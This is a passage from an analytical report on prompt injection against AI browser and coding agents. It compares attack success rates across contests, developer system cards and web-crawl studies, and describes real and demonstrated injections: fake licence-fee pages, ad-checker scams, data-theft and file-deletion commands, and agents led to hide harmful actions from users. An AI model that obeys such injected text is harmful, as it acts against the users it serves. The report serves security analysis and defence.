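Open-weight models have generally done worse in these tests than the Claude and GPT models, but some closed models also did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, was the weakest in the contest. In the transfer test, Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier had an attack success rate of 51 percent, close to the 53 percent for the open-weight Qwen3 VL. Secret weights gave no direct protection in the contest because participants wrote text and read the responses, which they could do equally well with either kind of model.

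Differences in training seem to explain more. Only 16 percent of the selected contest attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same company. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because 344 of the attacks were developed against it. But even if all 344 had worked again, it would have failed against at least 37 percent of the rest. Letting a model reason before acting may also help a little. Kimi K2 failed against 35 percent of the attacks without reasoning, and its reasoning version failed against 30 percent. Most models in the contest ran with reasoning off, so their rates may differ in normal use.

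However, developers rarely disclose what they changed between two models, so when outsiders attribute a difference to "training", they partly mean whatever remains after they have ruled out other causes. Training a model against prompt injection also doesn't guarantee a good result. SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model trained specifically to resist injections, was one of the models against which attackers succeeded at a faster rate as the contest went on.

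Safeguards around the model account for some of the gap in CAISI's 2026 test, though nobody has measured how much. CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, and the open-weight models with no filters added, as someone downloading the weights would get them. That comparison is realistic for a company choosing between a commercial service and a bare download, but it is weaker evidence of which model is more robust, because the company could add filters to the open-weight model. Z.ai's own service might also behave differently from the copy that CAISI ran.

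Gray Swan, by contrast, asked providers to switch such filters off. The Claude and GPT models still had some of the lowest attack success rates, so filters can't fully explain their lead. The contest is better evidence about the models themselves, while CAISI's test is a better guide to what a customer gets without extra work.

Open weights let attackers run a copy of the model on their own computers and practise for as long as they like, without a provider noticing and blocking them. The attacks they develop are most dangerous to other people running the same model. The contest's transfer results suggest that these attacks are much less useful against the most robust closed models, at least for attackers who learn only from the model's responses.

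CAISI also warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safety training. This matters more for jailbreaks than for indirect prompt injection, because the usual victim of an injection is the person running the agent, who has good reason to keep the protection.

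## What developers report about their own models

Outside testers usually have to attack the public version of a browser agent, with its safeguards running. The developer can switch the safeguards off, test a model before its release and see which layer stopped an attack. Its own tests therefore best show how much protection comes from the model and how much from the software around it. But the developer also picks the attacks, decides what to publish and sells the product.

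Anthropic's system cards report separate attack success rates for coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards. Readers can compare these rates across releases, but they have to check whether the tests have changed.

### A year of browser tests

In August 2025 Anthropic released a preview of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. In the company's tests, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without mitigations. Three months later, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent.

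The two figures come from different tests, and only the second includes safeguards. In November an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining many techniques already known to work. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 failed against 8.0 percent of the attacks it encountered. The safeguards from the August preview lowered this to 7.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and a new set lowered it to 1.4 percent. The older Sonnet 4 failed against 13.8 percent without safeguards and 2.0 percent with the new set. The new safeguards cut the rate by more than four fifths for either model, compared with about two fifths from replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

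In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, attack success depended heavily on the kind of agent. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. These two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards used 14 computer-use scenarios. If the February test also had 14, a single scenario would change the result by about 7 points.

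Anthropic followed with the 129-scenario browser test in July 2026 and one with 110 scenarios in September. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With the strongest safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.70 | 0 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.09 | 0 |
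| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64 | 0 |

The July and November results are hard to compare, because professional red teamers wrote the July attacks and an automated program made the November ones. The unprotected rate for Opus 4.8 is four times that of the older Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that Claude got worse. Nor do the rates of 1.4 and 0.08 percent show how much the safeguards improved. Comparisons within one test are safer. In July, attacks on the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded about an eighth as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and one in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8.

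### Probes and auto mode

The safeguards in the July and September browser tests, called auto mode, have two layers. Probes inspect the results of the agent's tool calls, such as the text of a fetched page, before the model acts on them, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier then checks the model's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A successful attack has to get past the probes, redirect the model, and produce an action that the classifier allows.

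The classifier can stop an attack without recognising it as one. Anthropic describes a case from its internal use, with no attacker involved, in which auto mode blocked Fable 5.1 from starting a second agent with a message falsely attributed to the user.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both layers independently, because one checks inputs and the other checks outputs. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one in 100 would get past both. But the misses could well be related, because an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as a routine email to a plausible address, may look harmless to both the probes and the classifier.

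Anthropic gives browser results only for no safeguards and for both layers together, so they don't show how much each layer contributes. Claude Cowork, where the test ran, always has the probes on, even for users who leave auto mode off. Those users' risk presumably lies between the two published rates.

Other tests in the July card measured the probes alone. In coding, the probes cut Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.03 to 2.09 percent. In computer use, they cut it only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight.

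The prompt injection sections of the July and September cards don't report how much auto mode reduces utility, for example how often it interrupts legitimate work.

### The same models on four tests

Anthropic's July card covers four prompt injection tests, which rank its models quite differently. The table shows results with thinking on and without probes or auto mode. The Gray Swan column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, and the others give the percentage of single attempts that succeeded.

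| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 3.70 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 29.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.93 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.03 | 7.14 | 31.5 |

Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rates in coding and browsing but the highest on Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays attacks from the company's public contests. Mythos 5 did well everywhere except in the browser, where attacks succeeded nearly a third of the time, making it one of the two worst models in the table for browsing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it highlighted the model's result on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best so far, but that result was a poor guide to the model's security in the browser.

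Letting a model think before acting doesn't have a consistent effect either. With thinking, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44 to 7.03 percent in coding but rose from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

### When the test changes and the model doesn't

The September card, for Fable 5.1, includes new results for models that Anthropic had already tested in July. Some of these results differ greatly from the July ones.

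Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent after the benchmark grew by nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. Fable 5's rate rose by a similar factor, from 2.8 percent in July, according to The Decoder, to 6.5 percent, which suggests that the test had become harder.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent in September and Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent in July, but on different versions of the benchmark. On the same version, Fable 5.1's rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's. Most of the attacks that still worked on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use.

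Gray Swan also had to test with Anthropic's blocking classifiers on, a new requirement for outside testers. These classifiers look for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. When the hacking classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of the model the user chose. This fallback seems to have made little difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.13 percent of the time when Opus 4.8 answered and 1.43 percent when Fable 5 answered.

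In the coding test, fallbacks mattered far more. Opus 5's attack success rate with thinking rose from 0.56 percent in July to 2.68 percent in September, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 13 to 27 out of 40. Opus 4.8 had answered 57 percent of the requests sent to Opus 5. If each model had failed at its July rate, the combined rate would have been

0.57 × 7.03 + 0.43 × 0.56 ≈ 4.2 percent

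The fallbacks are therefore more than enough to account for the increase.

Fable 5 shows the effect even more clearly. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking and biological weapons. Mythos 5's coding rate was 0.45 percent in July, while Fable 5's was 9.70 percent in September because Opus 4.8 answered 99 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5. The higher figure fairly measures what a customer would get on that kind of task, but it is almost no evidence about Fable 5 itself.

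Fable 5.1's rate in the same test was 9.26 percent, but no attack succeeded in the only 369 requests it answered itself. The hacking classifier had let those requests through, so they may have contained the milder attacks. It handed other requests to a model that was easier to hijack, so in this test a safeguard against hacking increased the risk of prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

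### The corrected labels

Gray Swan also found an error in its earlier tests of the Claude 5 models. It had labelled some runs "without thinking" when thinking was on, because a default setting had changed. The July tables for coding and computer use therefore compared two levels of thinking, not results with and without it.

The corrected September results suggest that thinking gives Opus 5 considerable protection, at least in computer use. Attacks succeeded 3.57 percent of the time with thinking actually off, compared with 0.18 percent with it on. July's results had shown little difference, at 0.39 percent without thinking and 0.54 percent with it. Sonnet 5's rate without thinking fell from 6.04 to 4.86 percent after the correction, but was still about twice its rate with thinking.

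In September, Anthropic reported results only with thinking on, because users can't switch it off in Claude Cowork. The July browser test also ran in Cowork, but its table includes results without thinking. Anthropic doesn't say whether those results are reliable.

### A stronger attacker

The coding attacker is Shade, a program made by Gray Swan. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, using the better-trained version of Shade that Gray Swan introduced in September.

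| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47 | 15.76 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93 | 18.21 |

The probes stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, but only about one fifth of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. Even with the probes on, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through fallbacks, and none worked in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. Some attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5 succeeded against the models themselves.

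Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test but plans to make it the main coding benchmark. The same card reports a much lower attack success rate for Opus 5, 0.39 percent, with the old attacker and the probes on.

### Attacks made for older models

In the browser test, the September rates were lower than July's. Opus 5's unprotected rate fell from 3.70 to 2.09 percent and Sonnet 5's from 0.93 to 0.28 percent. The largest difference was between Mythos 5, at 29.7 percent in July, and its twin Fable 5, at 6.04 percent in September. Anthropic doesn't explain these differences, but the set of scenarios had changed and fallbacks were now enabled.

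The fallbacks raised Fable 5.1's measured attack success rate. An older model took over in 16 percent of the attempts against it, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 17 percent of the attempts that went to Opus 4.8, but in under 1 percent of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. With auto mode on, one attack succeeded in the whole September test, against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

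Anthropic described the July browser test as adaptive. For the September test, it dropped that description and explained that the attacks had first been tried on Opus 4.7 and then run against newer models. In the older coding test, Gray Swan also trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the latest ones. This saves effort and lets Anthropic compare models on the same attacks, but a new model's attack success rate may be low partly because attacks made for its predecessors don't transfer well.

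The same doubt applies to auto mode, because neither card describes attackers who revised an attack after seeing auto mode stop it, as a patient real attacker would.

A bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws, can provide that kind of test. Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a live bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly. In July the company said the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up and that it would add the results later. The prompt injection section of September's card has no bounty result for Fable 5.1.

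### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an automated attacker trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. Anthropic gave the same reason for retiring an older Gray Swan benchmark.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results for the three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time against Sol, the most capable of the three. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna.

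Gray Swan's July benchmark ranks the same three models in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0 percent of the time, Terra 30.4 percent and Luna 43.9 percent. A customer who chose Luna for its low rate in OpenAI's tests would have chosen the least robust of the three on Gray Swan's. The two tests don't strictly contradict each other, because the gaps in OpenAI's figures are small and the attacks differ.

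According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection. If these are shares of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeeded 2.87 percent of the time, somewhat less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement only if OpenAI used the same test for both models. The direct injection score concerns users who try to override the developer's instructions, so it has little bearing on an agent that reads web pages.

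An average over all of OpenAI's test environments also doesn't separate web pages from emails, files or code. Anthropic covers the subject at greater length than OpenAI. Its section on prompt injection for Opus 5 takes up seven pages, while the section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts on page 15 and the next chapter starts on page 17.

SecurityWeek reports Google's published results for an automated attack that generates injected texts, discards those that fail and develops the promising ones. In an email scenario, the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. Between the two versions, Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on a large set of realistic attacks that aimed to extract sensitive information. The company says this training did not significantly affect performance on ordinary tasks.

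Google's rate of 53.6 percent is much higher than Anthropic's 1.4 percent from later the same year, but Google's attacker could keep refining its text against the model, and Anthropic's figure includes safeguards. Google adds five layers of defence to Gemini, including classifiers that look for injections, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. The comparison between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 appears to measure the models without these layers, so the finished product should do better. Google's figure is still useful because it shows how often a model can fail even after its developer has trained it to resist injections.

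Anthropic's July card gives a Gray Swan result of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts for Meta's Muse Spark, the lowest of any model from another company. In September the lowest was 9.2 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Such comparisons are valuable to customers, but it is awkward that they come from a competitor whose own models have the best results.

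According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's approach includes strengthened system prompts, a method for distinguishing untrusted text from the rest of the input, and a filter called Prompt Shields. To compare these protections with Anthropic's or Google's, a customer would also need an attack success rate and a description of the attacker.

All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 eight days later. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of Anthropic's new card, so the company still reports on it.

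### How far to trust a developer's figures

Developers benefit from low attack success rates. Anthropic said the November 2025 results informed its decision to open Claude for Chrome to all Max plan subscribers. It also chooses which environments go into the browser test and when to replace them.

Yet the company has published unflattering information. It reported that the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 more than 90 percent of the time, that Sonnet 5 does better in the browser than the company's more capable models, and that earlier tables contained an error. Fabrication seems a smaller worry than selection, because accurate numbers can still give too favourable a picture if a company tests with weak attackers or easy scenarios.

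Outsiders can't check the browser test because Anthropic hasn't published the scenarios or the attacks. Publishing the attacks would help criminals and could put them in the training data of later models, but withholding this material means readers have to accept the company's judgement on points that affect the result. For example, Anthropic checked the successful attacks in the September browser test by hand and says that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios. Outsiders might rate the severity differently if they could see the scenarios.

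Gray Swan's involvement makes the developers' results somewhat more credible, because it is a separate company, tests several developers' models on the same attacks, and found the mistake in the thinking labels. But it builds its benchmark with the developers whose models it tests.

### Has anyone solved browser injection?

After the July card was published, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. It contrasted the zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

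OpenAI doubts that any defence can ever be complete, as does David C, who has no model to sell. Anthropic's claim is of a different kind, since it reports how one product performed against a particular collection of attacks. OpenAI, too, has an interest in its claim, because a company whose agents will sometimes fail benefits if customers regard failure as unavoidable.

Anthropic's result is still a large practical improvement. An attacker who puts one of these texts on a web page today has very little chance against a browser agent running in auto mode, whereas a year earlier more than 1% of attacks succeeded against the company's best protected agent. The improvement is largely due to the safeguards. Without them, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so a web page can still redirect the model itself.

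The coding results give reason to doubt that the rate would stay at zero against a determined attacker. In the coding test, better training for the attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 with probes on from 0.39 to 18.21 percent, with the same model and scenarios. Anthropic has not published a browser test with an attacker trained that hard. Auto mode's action classifier, which the coding test left out, might resist such an attacker better than the probes did. A zero against similarly trained attackers who could practise on auto mode itself would be much stronger evidence for The Decoder's suggestion than another zero on attacks first written for Opus 4.7.

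## Injected instructions found on public websites

In most of the tests so far, researchers, contestants or developers wrote the attacks. To learn what other people have put on the web, researchers search large collections of saved pages for instructions aimed at AI systems. These searches count attempts but can't show whether any assistant that visited a page followed the instructions.

### How common they are

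Khodayari and colleagues, who revised their study in November 2026, give the most detailed count. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 typical phrasings and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers checked the matches, often judging near-identical ones as a group, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Many of the other matches came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

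The crawl's prevalence is therefore

9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

or about 8 pages per million. By host it is 285 in 24.8 million, or about 11 per million. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across an injection about once every three and a half years. The earlier example of low success rates at scale assumed one page in 10,000, about 12 times the measured rate.

However, agents don't read pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Even among popular sites, rates were higher for some subjects, including job listings, web hosting and shopping. An attacker can also design a page to rank highly for one search, so people who run that search face a much higher risk than average.

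Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additions account for most of the hosts, but they can't be used to estimate prevalence because the team searched only for pages that matched its phrasings.

Most of the 15,387 injections were copies or slight variations of others. Grouping texts that differed only in a few words produced 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95 percent of all cases. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, about once on each. A third template appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts.

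A filter that recognised those 54 templates would catch nearly everything in the collection, but it would do little against an attacker who writes something new.

### What the injectors want

Two researchers read each group of similar injections and labelled its apparent purpose. One injection could have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
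|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues' own figures suggest that much of the disruption they class as offensive is defensive. There are only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows, which means that most hosts with disruptive text also have text meant to protect content. Nearly all the disruptive injections are instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or endless repetition, and a site owner might well use them to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission.

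Most of the bot-detection injections are instructions for an AI to include a telltale phrase in its reply. Employers put them in job advertisements to spot automated applications, and forums put them in sign-up forms. Another 598, on 18 hosts, are instructions to contact a server or do something else that reveals the agent as a machine. These can look much like attempted data theft to an agent, and the bot-detection label depends on a human reader's guess about the author's motive.

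Promotion is closer to ordinary marketing abuse. It includes 1,040 injections that praise a product or some content, 502 that demand positive reviews, and 48 that recommend a job candidate to automated screening software.

The clearest signs of serious harm are 13 attempts to steal data and 157 injections with destructive commands, such as deleting files or a database. Together they make up about 1 percent of the collection, and even some of these are probably jokes. In its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, Google found that most injections came from individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks.

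Google also found that some site owners accept that an AI will summarise their page and only ask it to add useful context. Khodayari and colleagues don't list this benign use separately. One site instead tried to deter AI agents by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected most often target crawlers and scrapers, which gather web text in bulk. Search and summarisation tools are the second most common target, and relatively few injections are aimed at agents that can act for a user. The collection is therefore better evidence of a conflict between publishers and AI companies than of attacks on people who use browser agents.

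About 99 percent of the injections directly tell the model to abandon its task, and 43 percent add jailbreak-style language that claims to lift its restrictions.

### Where the text sits

About half of the injections (7,887) are in HTTP headers, the lines a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as a real injection, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. But many assistants would never receive these injections, because their software gives the model only the text of a page.

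*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts in 217 million crawled responses, or 0.14 per million. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 injections in headers, or about 4.5 per million addresses. Different counting rules could explain much of the gap, because one site can send the same header with thousands of pages. The two teams may also have differed on when a notice to AI agents counts as an injection.

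Some sites also publish a file called llms.txt to give information to AI systems. Few of these files contain injections, although they would be an obvious place for them. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* found injections in "a few" of 584,107 files. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, found two attempts on 113,457 sites.

About 87 percent of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection are invisible to readers. About 70 percent are in headers, comments, metadata and other places that a browser never displays. Most of the others are part of the page but hidden by its styling, for example with tiny letters or text in the same colour as the background.

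Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a very different share. In its *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, 37.8 percent of the injections were visible plain text. Injections in headers don't explain the difference, because only 236 of the 2,939 injections (8 percent) that Khodayari and colleagues could still find in the body of live pages were visible.

Their definition of "hidden" may explain some of the difference. It covers text whose contrast with the background falls below an accessibility threshold, and text outside the visible part of the page. A careful reader could probably see some of this text. Unit 42 counts a line in a page's footer as visible even though few visitors would notice it. The two collections also come from different sources, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages describe.

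Many injections stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages that had injections in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93 percent already had an injection three months earlier, 77 percent six months earlier and 66 percent a year earlier. This method favours durable injections because it misses any that were removed before October 2025. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in page elements no longer appeared when an automated browser loaded the page.

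### How often models complied, and why page format matters

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work. They randomly selected 100 different injections, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise it. They tested each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and people read every response.

The formats were plain text with the markup removed, the page's HTML, a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and the raw response, including headers. The figures below are percentages, and the last column excludes runs where the model produced no usable answer.

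| Page format | Followed the injection | Failed to answer | Followed, failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Snapshot | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| HTML | 1.1 | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| Raw response | 0.2 | 25.8 | 0.3 |

Removing the markup raised compliance, probably because it removed the evidence that someone had hidden the text. The HTML shows that a sentence is in an invisible block or has a font size of zero, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article.

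*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) uses an imitation council page about bin collections to show how hidden instructions can survive text extraction. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden. The text extractor dropped one in a code comment and one in an image description. It output the other four, including one in white text on a white background, as ordinary text, just like the collection days.

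This also means the 3.9 percent may be too low for injections that survive the conversion. Some of the 100 were probably in places that plain text leaves out, so they never reached a model.

Input length could also explain the difference. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, so the injection is a smaller part of what the model reads. Length is a poor explanation for the low rate on snapshots, which are short enough that few models failed on them. But a snapshot shows the page as rendered and may omit some hidden text, so the low rate doesn't prove that models used the structure.

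Failed runs make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. Some models produced no usable summary because these inputs were too long, and the study counts those runs as cases where the model did not follow the injection. Small models had the most trouble with long inputs, and they were also the most likely to follow the injection when they could read the page.

Correcting for the failed runs makes only a modest difference, though. If all of them had finished and the models had complied in 8 percent of them, the highest rate for any group of models in the study, compliance would have been about 2.7 percent on HTML and 2.3 percent on raw responses, still below the 3.9 percent on plain text. A developer who wants to reduce this risk therefore has some reason to keep a page's structure, but the run will fail if the raw page is too long for the model.

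The 8 percent is the rate for small models (up to 8 billion parameters) on plain text. The other groups followed the injection in 2.4 to 3.4 percent of plain-text runs. Across all formats, small models followed it 4.2 percent of the time, large open-weight models 1.2 percent, and medium-sized and closed models 0.6 percent. The closed group included only two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini.

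Closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1 percent of runs and small models in 4.8 percent. In six runs, the model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates are much lower than those in most tests with purpose-built attacks. One likely reason is that the injections are crude and old, and developers have had years to train models against their wording. The models had no tools when summarizing the pages, so the trials can't show whether an agent would have acted on the instructions. The sample counted each distinct wording once, however many pages carried it, so 3.9 percent is not the share of injected pages that work in practice.

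### A rise in malicious cases

Google ran its search on several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It looked for common phrasings of injected instructions, had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text was related to the page's subject, and had people review the results. Cases in the malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction, rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

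Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the 32 percent rise is hard to interpret. If there were fewer than about 90 independent cases in November, chance alone could easily produce a rise of this size. A single owner who copied an injection across a large site could also produce it. Google describes the data-theft injections as few and unsophisticated, and it saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

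### Cases reported by security companies

Security companies see pages that a general crawl can miss, and they have found some injections with clear criminal intent. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, and says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against an ad checker in real use.

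Unit 42 grades injections by the harm they would do if they succeeded, not by how likely they are to succeed. Attempts to destroy data, which it rates as critical, made up 14.2 percent of its cases, while requests for irrelevant output were the largest group at 28.6 percent. Google also found pages with commands to delete a user's files, but considered the simple example it examined unlikely to succeed.

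*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two more elaborate campaigns from 2026. In one, a fake documentation site for a Python library told agents they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for the library would find the page. Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each leading to a similar website. In the other campaign, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank told models to treat it as the official DeBank site.

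Zscaler tested both with 26 models. For the first, it built an agent with a simulated payment tool and no spending limit. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models paid. For the second, no model accepted the fake site when it also received the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the fake site legitimate when shown it among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when shown it alone.

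The licence scam probably did better than most real injections because paying a small fee for a key is normal in a programmer's work. It makes a plausible request, as OpenAI says effective attacks now do, while most injections in the crawl are blunt orders. The results come from a closed test with no real money, although Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact".

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten injections that the company Forcepoint found on live sites, and says that a real-world action follows in every case. Its evidence is the text of the pages, and it identifies no agent that obeyed. Some of the injections look malicious, including one that requests a $5,000 payment and one that seeks a secret key. Others are more like pranks. One cites copyright and asks for a poem about corn, and Sewani classifies it as a sophisticated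 denial-of-service attack.

Sewani also takes repeated text on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Copying is a simpler explanation, since anyone can take an amusing injection from another page. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same repetition on a larger scale and say that their data don't show coordination.

The companies' reports overlap. The site asking for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists. A page that tries to make agents buy running shoes appears in Unit 42's report and among the sites that Zscaler linked to its GitHub account. Adding up the companies' examples would therefore count some attackers twice.

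Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw prompt injection tools on sale from about $150 a month. According to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, the sellers advertise on closed criminal forums. The advertisements show that some criminals expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

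### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search for known phrases misses injections that use new or disguised wording or appear inside images, and their phrase list wasn't designed for languages other than English. Skilled attackers are more likely to avoid familiar phrases, so the injections in the collection are probably cruder than those on the web as a whole.

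Common Crawl leaves out most pages that require a login, including much of social media. Google says it has seen injections on social media and plans to study them separately. Searches of the public web also miss emails and private documents, which AI assistants read too.

An attacker can also show the injection only to AI agents and send everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a harmless page. Studies of archived pages can't detect this. Security companies can catch some cases by visiting suspicious sites with software that resembles an agent, but they can't tell from these samples how common the practice is.

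### Attempts and confirmed victims

None of these reports, the latest from November 2026, confirms that anyone lost money or data because of an injection on a public website. Press coverage can give a stronger impression. Help Net Security's article is titled *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but the Google and Forcepoint findings it covers are only about what is on web pages.

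The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there are none. A crawler saves the page but doesn't record which agents read it. Agent developers and payment companies may have such records, but they have little reason to publish them. Some victims may never notice, since participants in Gray Swan's contest got agents to take harmful actions and hide them from the user.

Zscaler came closest to finding a victim. The licence scam also accepted about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and the wallet named on the page had received payments. But these were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't have proved that an AI agent made it, because the site offered the same fake key to human programmers.

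## Demonstrated attacks on released browsers and assistants

In a case report, researchers write the injected instructions themselves and show that a released product can follow them and do something harmful. They normally use their own accounts and test data, so no customer loses anything.

Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor about a flaw first and withholding the details until it is fixed or a deadline has passed. This gives the vendor time to protect its customers but requires the vendor's cooperation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes data theft and other attacks on AI browsers without naming the products, because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

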